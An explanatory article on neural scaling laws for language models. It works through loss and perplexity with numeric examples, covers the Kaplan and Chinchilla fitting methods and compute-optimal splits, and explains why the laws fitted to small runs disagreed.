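# Can Scaling Laws Predict a Model's Performance Before It Is Trained?

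## Loss, scale and performance

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's prediction error to its size, the amount of data it was trained on and the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers find the formula by training a series of small networks, measuring the error of each and fitting a curve to the results. They can then extrapolate the curve to predict the error of a larger network that nobody has trained yet.

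Developers of large language models use such curves to plan training runs that cost too much to repeat. The curves usually show the loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, on the vertical axis. Users care more about whether the model can do tasks such as fixing a bug or answering a medical question. Developers can therefore forecast the loss accurately and still be surprised by how well or badly the model does these tasks.

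### From a sentence to a loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A short common word is often one token, and a rarer word is often several. A separate program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens. The model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. During training, an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers run this process over a very large body of text in a stage called pretraining. The resulting model, before any further training, is called the base model.

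Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token, and take these imaginary probabilities:

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| really | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| like | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| chocolate | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The logarithms add up to 12.21, and dividing by four tokens gives a loss of 3.05 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A model that put a probability of 1 on every correct token would have a loss of zero. Researchers measure the loss on held-out data, meaning text kept out of training, because a model can memorise the text it trained on.

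The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here the perplexity is about 21, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had to pick among 21 equally likely tokens.

The loss can also be read as a file size. Using logarithms to base 2 instead of base *e* gives the loss in bits. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) explains that this is the number of bits needed to store the text for a reader who has the same model. The 12.21 nats of the example are 17.6 bits. The sentence takes up 23 bytes including spaces, so the model achieves 0.77 bits per byte, compared with 8 for the uncompressed text.

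Bits per byte matters because the loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose a second model's tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.0125 and 0.8. Their product is 0.01, the probability the first model gave the whole word. The total loss is still 12.21 nats, but it is now averaged over five tokens instead of four, so the loss per token drops to 2.44 and the perplexity to 11.5. The second model predicts the sentence no better than the first, and its bits per byte are still 0.77. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for the tokenizer in another way, by raising the perplexity to the power of the ratio of the two token counts. Here, 11.5 to the power of 5/4 gives the first model's perplexity of 21.

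In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released loss measurements for the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of held-out code, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the series may not correct for the switch.

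A loss figure also means little unless the reader knows which text it was measured on. Evaluators commonly use a single body of held-out text that mixes many kinds of language, as *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) points out. Its benchmark measures models on 546 separate domains. The choice of text may matter less for comparing models of one family. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) tested models on several kinds of text besides the web pages they had been trained on, and found that loss on the other texts improved along with loss on web text, differing from it by a roughly constant amount.

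### Compute and the power law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training. For every token that passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2*N* operations for *N* parameters. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice that, another 4*N*. Over *D* training tokens the total is therefore

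*C* ≈ 6*ND*.

A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The rule is an approximation. In deriving it, Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers and the extra computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. For models that send each token through only some of their parameters, *N* counts only the parameters in use.

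A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For loss and compute, a common form is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *kC*⁻ᵇ,

where *k* and *b* are positive constants that come from the fit. *E* is the irreducible loss, the level that the curve approaches but never passes. Some of it lies in the text itself, since nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The rest, *L* minus *E*, is the reducible loss, and only this part follows the power law. The next table uses imaginary numbers again: an irreducible loss of 1.5, and an exponent such that ten times the compute removes 20% of the reducible loss.

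| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.500 | – |
| 10 | 0.800 | 2.300 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 2.140 | 0.160 |
| 1,000 | 0.512 | 2.012 | 0.128 |
| 10,000 | 0.410 | 1.910 | 0.102 |

Compute increases tenfold from each row to the next. Each increase removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute improvement gets smaller. Halving the reducible loss takes nearly 1,300 times the compute.

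If both axes are logarithmic, the reducible loss falls on a straight line, so a forecaster can extrapolate by extending it. But the line is straight only if the estimate of *E*, the irreducible loss, is right. Someone who saw just the first two rows and assumed no irreducible loss would conclude that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the whole loss by 0.92. They would predict a loss of 2.116 at 100 units of compute, close to the true 2.140. At 10,000 units they would predict 1.791, which is too low by 0.12, about five times the earlier error. Kaplan and colleagues fit their laws without a constant for irreducible loss and found that doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, but they noted that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

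A fitted scaling law holds only for one training recipe, meaning the data, architecture, optimiser and hyperparameters that stay fixed while the scale changes. Hyperparameters are settings a developer chooses before training, such as the size of each step the optimiser takes.

### Three meanings of "predicting performance"

A developer may want to predict the larger base model's loss, its score on a downstream task, or what the finished model will be able to do after post-training. A downstream task tests something other than next-token prediction, such as the ability to solve programming problems. Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into a product.

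Success with one of these forecasts is weak evidence that the others will succeed. To test a loss forecast, a developer fits a curve to small runs, records the prediction, then trains the large model and compares its loss with the prediction. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a test in which runs using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute accurately predicted its loss. OpenAI chose loss in part because it is less noisy than other measures. The result supports the loss curve but doesn't show whether the model's abilities can be predicted.

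The loss is an average over every token, while a task may depend on very few of them. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.99. Its arithmetic goes from nearly always wrong to nearly always right, but the overall loss falls by less than 0.0005 nats, which is too little to notice on a chart. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) gives an extreme case of the opposite mismatch, in which a model that can never output the letter Z has infinite perplexity but may still be arbitrarily capable.

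Forecasting a task score requires a second curve, from compute or loss to the score, and the accuracy of those forecasts has to be checked separately. OpenAI fitted such a curve for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and predicted GPT-4's results well on most of it. The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method works only where smaller models solve a problem at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no success rate to extrapolate. By definition, such a method cannot predict emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models, appear in larger ones, and cannot be foreseen from the smaller models' scores. OpenAI also noted that models had got worse with scale on some tasks, and found that GPT-4 reversed the trend on one of them.

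Post-training uses its own data and compute, which pretraining curves do not include. The base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. However, Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's published losses barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all of the company's progress in that period to post-training and to models that reason before they answer. Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public and found that, with the base model's perplexity held fixed, newer finished models still improved on a combined benchmark score at 52% of the pace of the best public models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), a gain that base-model loss alone would not have predicted.

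### Why developers want the forecast, and where it came from

OpenAI's main reason for predicting performance is that extensive tuning is not feasible on a run as large as GPT-4's, so developers have to use smaller runs to make their choices. Developers can also use a fitted curve to calculate what they would need to reach a target performance. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), for example, starts from a target error rate in each of several fields and calculates how much data it would take to get there, with language needing the most. Having some idea of a model's abilities before training also lets developers prepare safety measures and make better decisions about release. Pachocki proposes perplexity as a common measure on which competing companies could base shared safety standards.

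The method is older than large language models. *Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993) describes how researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories decided whether to train their new network for reading handwritten digits on the full set of 60,000 examples, which would take three weeks. They argued that picking the network that did best on a small sample was risky, because the error curves of two networks can cross as the data grow. They instead modelled each network's error curves, with the error on new examples falling towards a limit *a* as a power law and the error on the training examples rising towards the same limit. If the two approach it at the same rate, their sum is constant at 2*a* and their difference is a pure power law. Both quantities then form straight lines on logarithmic axes, which are easy to extend. From three measurements on smaller training sets, they predicted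 that the new network would make less than half the errors of the old one. The result of the full training agreed well with this prediction.

In the same period, Shun'ichi Amari and other theorists derived that error should fall as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of −0.5, −1 or −2 depending on the assumptions. In *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, Müller, Finke and colleagues found the predicted exponent of −1 in small simulated networks with plenty of data.

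In real applications, error turned out to fall much more slowly as training data grew. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used roughly 50 years of processor time at Baidu to train networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on successively larger subsets of data. Error followed a power law in all four fields, but the exponents were mostly between −0.07 and −0.35, and about −0.066 for models predicting the next word. Halving the error takes four times the data at an exponent of −0.5, but some 39,000 times the data at −0.066.

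Hestness and colleagues also described where the power law stops holding. With too little data, a network does no better than guessing, as their image classifiers did below about 25 pictures per category, and runs in that region cannot be used to estimate the slope. With enough data, they expected error to level off at an irreducible minimum, though they had seen this only in toy problems. The review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) collects cases in which more data does not improve a learning method's performance.

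All of these curves had the amount of data on the horizontal axis. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put data and model size into one formula. Its core is

error = *an*⁻ᵅ + *bm*⁻ᵝ + *c*,

with *n* for the amount of data, *m* for the number of parameters and *c* for the floor. If the model is too small for its data, the middle term dominates and more data stops helping; if the data are too few, a bigger model stops helping. They tested extrapolation by fitting the formula only to networks with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the data. On the larger configurations the predictions were off by 4.5% on average for ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and by 0.5% for WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. The largest language model in the study had 41 million parameters,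 and the hyperparameters stayed constant throughout. Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, took the approach to language models with billions of parameters.

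## How a scaling law is fitted to small training runs

Fitting a scaling law is ordinary curve fitting in which every data point is a trained model. Researchers generally go through six steps:

1. Choose a grid of small runs, each with its own number of parameters and training tokens.
2. Fix the training recipe, so that the runs differ only in scale.
3. Train the models and record the loss of each one at the end of its run.
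4. Choose a formula with a few unknown constants.
5. Find the values of the constants that bring the formula closest to the recorded losses.
6. Extend the fitted formula to the parameters and tokens of the planned model.

A fixed recipe can still vary some settings between runs. Larger models, for example, need a lower learning rate, which sets the size of the optimiser's steps. Kaplan and colleagues therefore used a fixed rule to calculate the learning rate from the number of parameters. The rule gives about 0.0013 for a model with 1 million parameters and 0.00035 for one with 1 billion.

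### The first large study of language models

Kaplan and colleagues carried out the first large study of scaling laws for language models. They trained transformers, the network design behind most large language models, ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. A standard run processed 131 billion tokens (250,000 optimiser steps of about 524,000 tokens each), which is roughly six passes through the full dataset. So *D* in their formulas means the size of the dataset, not the number of tokens processed.

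The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. Models with different numbers of layers fell on a single curve when the researchers left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers. A forecaster can therefore describe a model's size with one number, *N*.

The researchers studied parameters, data and compute separately. For parameters, they trained models of many sizes on the full dataset until the loss had nearly stopped falling. For data, they trained one model on smaller and smaller parts of the dataset, stopping each run when the loss on held-out text no longer improved. For compute, they looked up which model size had the lowest loss at each budget. All three sets of results followed power laws:

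| What limits the model | Fitted law | Effect of a tenfold increase on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | *L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)⁰·⁰⁷⁶ | −16% |
| Data | *L* = (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)⁰·⁰⁹⁵ | −20% |
| Compute | *L* = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)⁰·⁰⁵⁰ | −11% |

Compute in the last row is given in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The law in that row applies when the model size is the best one for each compute budget. It is also corrected for batch size, the number of tokens the optimiser processes per step, because large batches save time but waste some compute.

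One more formula covers models that are short of both parameters and data:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / *N*)⁰·⁷⁴ + 1.8 × 10¹³ / *D*]⁰·¹⁰³.

With unlimited data, the term containing *D* vanishes and the loss is a power law in *N* with the same exponent as before, 0.076. With unlimited parameters, the loss is a power law in *D*. The formula fitted the results well except on the smallest dataset, of about 20 million tokens, where one pass through the data took only 40 optimiser steps.

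Kaplan and colleagues left single-layer networks out of their fits because the step from one layer to two made a visible bump in the curve. For the parameter law, they also excluded the largest models, which had not finished converging. They report that including these runs would have changed the constants only marginally. They preferred power laws because other functions, such as logarithms, fitted much worse. They said they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of the laws.

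The laws contradict each other if extended far enough. In this study, the best way to use more compute was mostly to train a larger model, with *N* growing as *C*⁰·⁷³ and the data only as *C*⁰·²⁷. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.4 times as large but trained on less than twice the data. At this rate of data growth, the data law implies that the loss can fall no faster than about *C*⁻⁰·⁰³, while the compute law has it falling as *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵. The two curves cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats, though the compute and model size could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that their laws must break down at or before that point, and conjectured that 1.7 nats might be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss of their text.

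### A formula with an irreducible loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included the irreducible loss in the formula from the start:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ.

*D* is now the number of tokens processed, since the models saw each piece of text at most once. *E* is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have. *A*/*N*ᵅ is the extra loss from having only *N* parameters, since a transformer of limited size falls short of the ideal predictor however well it is trained. *B*/*D*ᵝ is the extra loss from ending training after *D* tokens. Rosenfeld and colleagues had fitted a formula of the same form to much smaller networks.

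Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They never published the raw results, but other researchers have recovered data for 245 of the runs from a chart. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), these runs used between 245 million and 318 billion tokens. Hoffmann's group recorded the training loss, smoothed to remove the jumps from step to step. This loss can stand in for the loss on held-out data because each batch of text was new to the model when it made its predictions.

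They then estimated in three ways how the best model size and the best amount of data grow with compute.

**Lowest loss at each level of compute.** The researchers trained models of several fixed sizes four times each, varying the planned number of tokens by a factor of 16. Each run gave a curve of loss against compute. At 1,500 levels of compute, they recorded which run had the lowest loss, its model size and how many tokens it had processed by then. They fitted power laws to these points and found that the best model size *N* and the best number of tokens *D* both grew with compute *C* as *C*⁰·⁵⁰.

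**Equal-compute curves.** Here the researchers fixed a budget and varied how to spend it. At 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, for example, a model with 100 million parameters can train on 10 billion tokens, and a model with 1 billion parameters can train on only 1 billion. Small models do badly because they have too few parameters, and large ones because they see too little text, so a plot of the final loss against model size has a valley. The researchers fitted a parabola to each valley,

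*L* = *p*(log *N*)² + *q* log *N* + *r*,

whose lowest point lies at log *N* = −*q*/2*p*. They did this for nine budgets, up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and drew a straight line through the nine lowest points on logarithmic axes. The best *N* grew as *C*⁰·⁴⁹ and the best *D* as *C*⁰·⁵¹. Extending the line to the budget of Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model at the time, meant extrapolating by a factor of about 190.

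*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method needs no complicated fitting and that Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon have used it. The method gives the best model size for a budget, but not the five constants needed to predict the loss for any other combination of size and data. The valleys are also not exact parabolas, which can bias the estimated optimum.

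**Direct fit.** The researchers searched for all five constants at once, using the final losses of the runs from both of the other methods. For each run they took the difference *r* between the logarithm of the predicted loss and the logarithm of the recorded loss. The usual approach, least squares, minimises the sum of the squared differences, but it lets a few odd runs dominate: a run that is off by 10% counts as much as 10,000 runs that are off by 0.1%. Hoffmann and colleagues used the Huber error instead, which is

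*r*²/2 if |*r*| is at most *δ*, and *δ*(|*r*| − *δ*/2) if it is larger,

with *δ* set to 0.001. The error grows with the square of small differences but only in proportion to large ones, so the run that is off by 10% now counts as much as about 200 of the others. With a larger *δ*, the fit followed the smallest runs too closely and predicted larger held-out runs poorly.

To minimise the total error they used L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the constants in a direction that lowers the error. The algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The researchers therefore ran it from a grid of starting points, 4,500 combinations in all, and kept the best result:

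*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/*D*⁰·²⁸.

These constants became widely used, but *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later showed that rounding and an optimiser that stopped too early had distorted them.

### Dividing a budget between size and data

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can use the formula to find the compute-optimal model. The task is to minimise *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ while keeping 6*ND* equal to *C*. Substituting *D* = *C*/6*N* leaves an expression in *N* alone, and setting its derivative to zero gives

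*αA*/*N*ᵅ = *βB*/*D*ᵝ.

Making the model 1% larger lowers *A*/*N*ᵅ by about *α*%. To stay within the budget, the developer must then cut the data by about 1%, which raises *B*/*D*ᵝ by about *β*%. The condition is met at the best split, where the decrease equals the increase and moving a little compute between model size and data would not lower the sum of the two terms.

Combining the condition with *C* = 6*ND* gives

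*N* = *G*(*C*/6)ᵃ and *D* = (1/*G*)(*C*/6)ᵇ,

where *a* = *β*/(*α* + *β*), *b* = *α*/(*α* + *β*), and *G* is *αA*/*βB* raised to the power 1/(*α* + *β*). The exponents *a* and *b* always add up to 1. If *α* and *β* are equal, both are one half, and the model and its data should grow at the same rate. The rounded constants give 0.45 for *a* and 0.55 for *b*, and Hoffmann and colleagues report 0.46 and 0.54. All three of their methods therefore recommend increasing size and data in roughly equal proportion, in conflict with the 0.73 and 0.27 of Kaplan and colleagues.

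The same condition shows how fast the loss falls when developers spend compute in the best way. At the optimum, *B*/*D*ᵝ equals *α*/*β* times *A*/*N*ᵅ, so the whole reducible loss is

(1 + *α*/*β*) × *A*/*N*ᵅ.

Since *N* grows as *C*ᵃ, the law in two variables becomes a law in compute alone, with the reducible loss falling as *C* to the power −*αa*, which is −*αβ*/(*α* + *β*). With the published constants, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. The exponent is smaller than both *α* and *β* because the added compute has to be split between parameters and data.

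### A prediction worked by hand

DeepMind used these results to plan Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The published constants give its predicted loss in a few lines:

- 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,868, and 406.4 / 4,868 = 0.083.
- 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,517, and 410.7 / 2,517 = 0.163.
- The total is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 nats per token.

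Most of the predicted loss is irreducible. The reducible part is 0.25 nats, and two-thirds of it comes from the limited amount of data. Small changes in the constants matter at this scale. The same calculation gives 1.92 with the unrounded values that Besiroglu and colleagues found in the paper's source file.

The next table shows the published formula's results for Gopher, Chinchilla and the split that the formula recommends for Chinchilla's compute budget. Gopher used about 14% less compute than the other two, according to the 6*ND* rule.

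| | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Formula's optimum | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 0.108 | 0.132 | 1.93 |

Gopher has too many parameters for the amount of data it was trained on. Chinchilla is more than twice as large as the formula's optimum, but its predicted loss is less than 0.01 higher. Near the optimum, loss changes so little with model size that the best size is hard to determine, while the loss at that size is much easier to predict. The three methods could therefore give best sizes ranging from 40 to 70 billion parameters for Gopher's budget without implying very different losses. DeepMind chose a size for Chinchilla at the upper end of that range.

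### Learning-rate decay and which losses count

Developers usually raise the learning rate during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually, often along half a cosine wave, until the planned end of training. While the rate is high, the optimiser takes large steps and keeps overshooting the parameter values that would give the lowest loss. As the rate falls, the parameters settle and the loss drops further.

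A model's loss partway through a run is higher than it would have been if the developer had planned to stop there, because the learning rate has not finished falling. Halfway through a schedule of 130 billion tokens, for example, the learning rate is still about half its peak, and the loss is higher than that of a finished run with a schedule of 65 billion tokens. If researchers include such mid-run losses in a fit, they underestimate how well a model can do with less data. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this had contributed to the earlier advice to favour model size over data. In their own runs they matched the schedule to the number of tokens, and found that a schedule more than 25% too long clearly worsened the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the choice of schedule made little difference to a small model, as long as it included a warm-up and the learning rate ended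 near zero.

Matching the schedule takes a lot of compute because each token count needs its own run from the beginning. Some researchers instead do one long run at a constant learning rate and branch off short cooldowns at several points, in which the rate falls quickly to its final value. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) obtained every point on its equal-compute curves this way. For example, separate runs of 10, 20, 40 and 80 billion tokens take 150 billion tokens in total. A single run of 80 billion takes 95 billion, including a cooldown at each of the four points that is a tenth as long as the training before it.

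Developers can save even more compute by ignoring the problem and using the losses they recorded during ordinary runs. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, tested this by fitting more than 1,000 laws to published training records of 485 models from more than 40 families. Models in a family shared an architecture and training data but differed in scale. In each test, the researchers set aside a family's largest models, fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the smaller ones, and compared its predictions with the losses near the end of the largest models' training.

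Fitting the scaling law to losses from throughout the training runs gave much better predictions than fitting it only to losses from the end. The exception was the very beginning of training, when the loss is erratic and sometimes rises. For some model families, including Meta's OPT and the open research models called Pythia, the error exceeded 15% with all the data and fell to between 4% and 10% when the researchers excluded losses from the first 10 billion tokens. Excluding more had little effect.

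This result doesn't remove the objection to mid-run losses, because a bias too small to spoil a forecast of a larger model's loss can still lead a developer to choose the wrong model size. Choshen and colleagues tested how well a law makes such forecasts, and counted an error of 4% as about the best one can expect. In the worked example, 4% of Chinchilla's loss is 0.08 nats, which is more than the difference between the best and worst rows of the table.

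### How many runs, and of what size

Choshen and colleagues based their 4% standard partly on noise. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, which determines things like the parameters' starting values, can end with losses up to about 4% apart. Kaplan and colleagues saw less variation within their own recipe, about 0.02 nats. Choshen and colleagues also tested a baseline that assumes the large model will do no better than the best small one. Its error averaged 18%, so even a rough scaling law is much more accurate than this baseline.

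Because of the noise, the number of models matters as well as their size. Models closer to the target in size generally gave better predictions, but adding a larger model sometimes made the prediction worse because its training run had turned out unusually well or badly. One Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters had this effect. Researchers can't easily spot such a run in advance. Choshen and colleagues tried predicting each model from the others and treating the worst-predicted one as suspect, but in 58% of cases removing it led to the worst possible error on the real target.

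One recommendation is to train about five models of different sizes instead of repeating one size with several seeds, because each model adds information about scale and also averages out some of the noise. The models can be small. In three families, the four smallest models were enough to predict the largest model's performance with an error below 10%, and in the Pythia family predictions remained reliable for a model 34 times larger than any in the fit.

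A developer who can't train five models has two other options. The first is to train the target model itself for about 30% of the planned run and extrapolate, which needs no assumption about model size. The second is to take *A* and *α* from another family's law and train a single small model to estimate the remaining constants. For OLMo, an open model family, the second method predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from a 1-billion-parameter one to within 1%. For OPT, it was off by 37% when extrapolating from 8.7 billion parameters to 175 billion, and by 15% when starting from 30 billion. Borrowing constants can save a great deal of compute, but a developer can't know beforehand whether the error for a new family will be small, as for OLMo, or large, as for OPT.

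The runs also need to differ in their ratio of tokens to parameters. Many developers train every small model at the same ratio, often about 20 tokens per parameter, because that is close to compute-optimal. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, showed why this makes a poor grid. If *D* is always 20*N*, size and data grow together, and a fit can hardly tell which of them lowered the loss. When *α* and *β* are equal, it can't tell at all, because the formula becomes

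*L* = *E* + (*A* + *B*/20ᵅ)/*N*ᵅ,

and the runs determine only the sum in brackets.

Suppose both exponents are 0.3. A law with *A* = 400 and *B* = 400 then predicts almost exactly the same loss for every run on the grid as a law with *A* = 500 and *B* = 154. But for a model with 1 billion parameters and 200 tokens per parameter, the two predictions differ by 0.10 nats, and we can't tell from the small runs which one to trust.

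In real fits the exponents are close but not equal, so the constants are very uncertain but not wholly undetermined. Kricheli and colleagues tested the effect by training about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. In 97.3% of comparisons, laws predicted held-out runs better when they were fitted to grids where size and data varied more independently. These models are tiny by current standards, but the argument from the formula does not depend on their size. The researchers also derived a test that a developer can apply to a grid before training anything, and applied it to 24 published studies. Eleven passed, including Hoffmann and colleagues' study, whose runs ranged from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter. Most of the 13 that failed missed the threshold by less than a factor of four, so they separated size from data only weakly.

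A grid with a single ratio is still enough to predict the planned model's loss if that model will have the same number of tokens per parameter as the small runs. The developer can then treat the sum in brackets as one constant and fit a power law in *N* alone. The fitted law can't show whether a different split between size and data would have been better.

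## Why laws fitted to small runs disagree

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73, and they advised developers to increase model size much faster than data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.50 and advised developers to increase model size and data at the same rate.

The two laws recommend very different models for a large training run. For Chinchilla's budget of about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan and colleagues' law recommends a model with about 820 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. Chinchilla had less than a tenth as many parameters and more than ten times the data, and it outperformed larger models with similar budgets. This result showed that Chinchilla's law gave better advice, but it didn't explain why Kaplan and colleagues' law was wrong. Two groups found the causes in 2024.

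### Parameters missing from the count

A transformer has an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left these parameters out of *N*, and Hoffmann and colleagues included them. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced much of the conflict to this difference, combined with the small size of Kaplan and colleagues' models.

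Embeddings make up most of a very small model and hardly any of a large one. The table grows in proportion to the width of the network. The rest of the network grows with the cube of the width, if depth and width increase together. From the sizes of Hoffmann and colleagues' models, Pearce and Song estimated that a network with *M* other parameters has about 47,491 × *M*¹ᐟ³ embedding parameters:

| Parameters without embeddings | Embedding parameters | Embeddings as a share of the total |
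|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.7 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 10 million | 51% |
| 100 million | 22 million | 18% |
| 1 billion | 47 million | 5% |

In the smallest models, the total therefore grows only as the cube root of *M*. The term *A*/*N*ᵅ in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula then falls as *M* to the power −*α*/3, so *α*/3 replaces *α* in the calculation of the best split. With *α* = 0.348 and *β* = 0.366, this raises the exponent from *β*/(*α* + *β*) = 0.51 to *β*/(*α*/3 + *β*) = 0.76. So even if the formula were exactly right, a researcher who trained small models and ignored the embeddings would conclude that model size should grow much faster than data.

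Pearce and Song checked this by using the formula to generate artificial loss curves for 20 models that covered the range of sizes Kaplan and colleagues studied. A power law fitted to these curves had an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. From the same training runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

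The same simulation explains most of the disagreement about how fast loss falls with compute. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the reducible loss falls with an exponent of about 0.155. When Pearce and Song fitted the simulated curves using Kaplan and colleagues' method, which leaves out embeddings and irreducible loss, they got 0.066. This is close to the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before correcting for batch size.

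### Warm-up and tuning

Embeddings explained only part of the disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues' runs gave an exponent of 0.88 for model size before they corrected for batch size, and 0.73 afterward. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce the 0.88 exponent and then remove its causes one at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text.

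| Setup | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and optimiser settings instead, with no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The last layer of the network turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they calculated compute. Leaving it out understates compute by roughly 10% for the largest of Porian and colleagues' models and 90% for the smallest.

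Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. A small model on a small budget should finish training in fewer tokens than that, but it had to train for longer to get past the warm-up. The amount of data needed at small budgets therefore looked too high, and it seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warm-up tokens as it had parameters.

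The learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues blamed for the conflict, seems to explain little of it. Matching the decay to the length of each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and Pearce and Song got 0.49 with tiny models whether they used matched decay or none. Decay still matters for forecasting the loss itself, because Porian and colleagues found that it lowered the loss substantially, and by more at larger budgets.

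The remaining gap came from hyperparameters. Kaplan and colleagues' large batches left small models with only a few hundred optimiser steps. Porian and colleagues searched for the best batch size and learning rate on models of up to 108 million parameters, fitted power laws to the results and used them to set both values for every model. They also adjusted how long the optimiser averages over past steps, which was essential with small batches. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the resulting law gives a model size within 15% of the one DeepMind chose.

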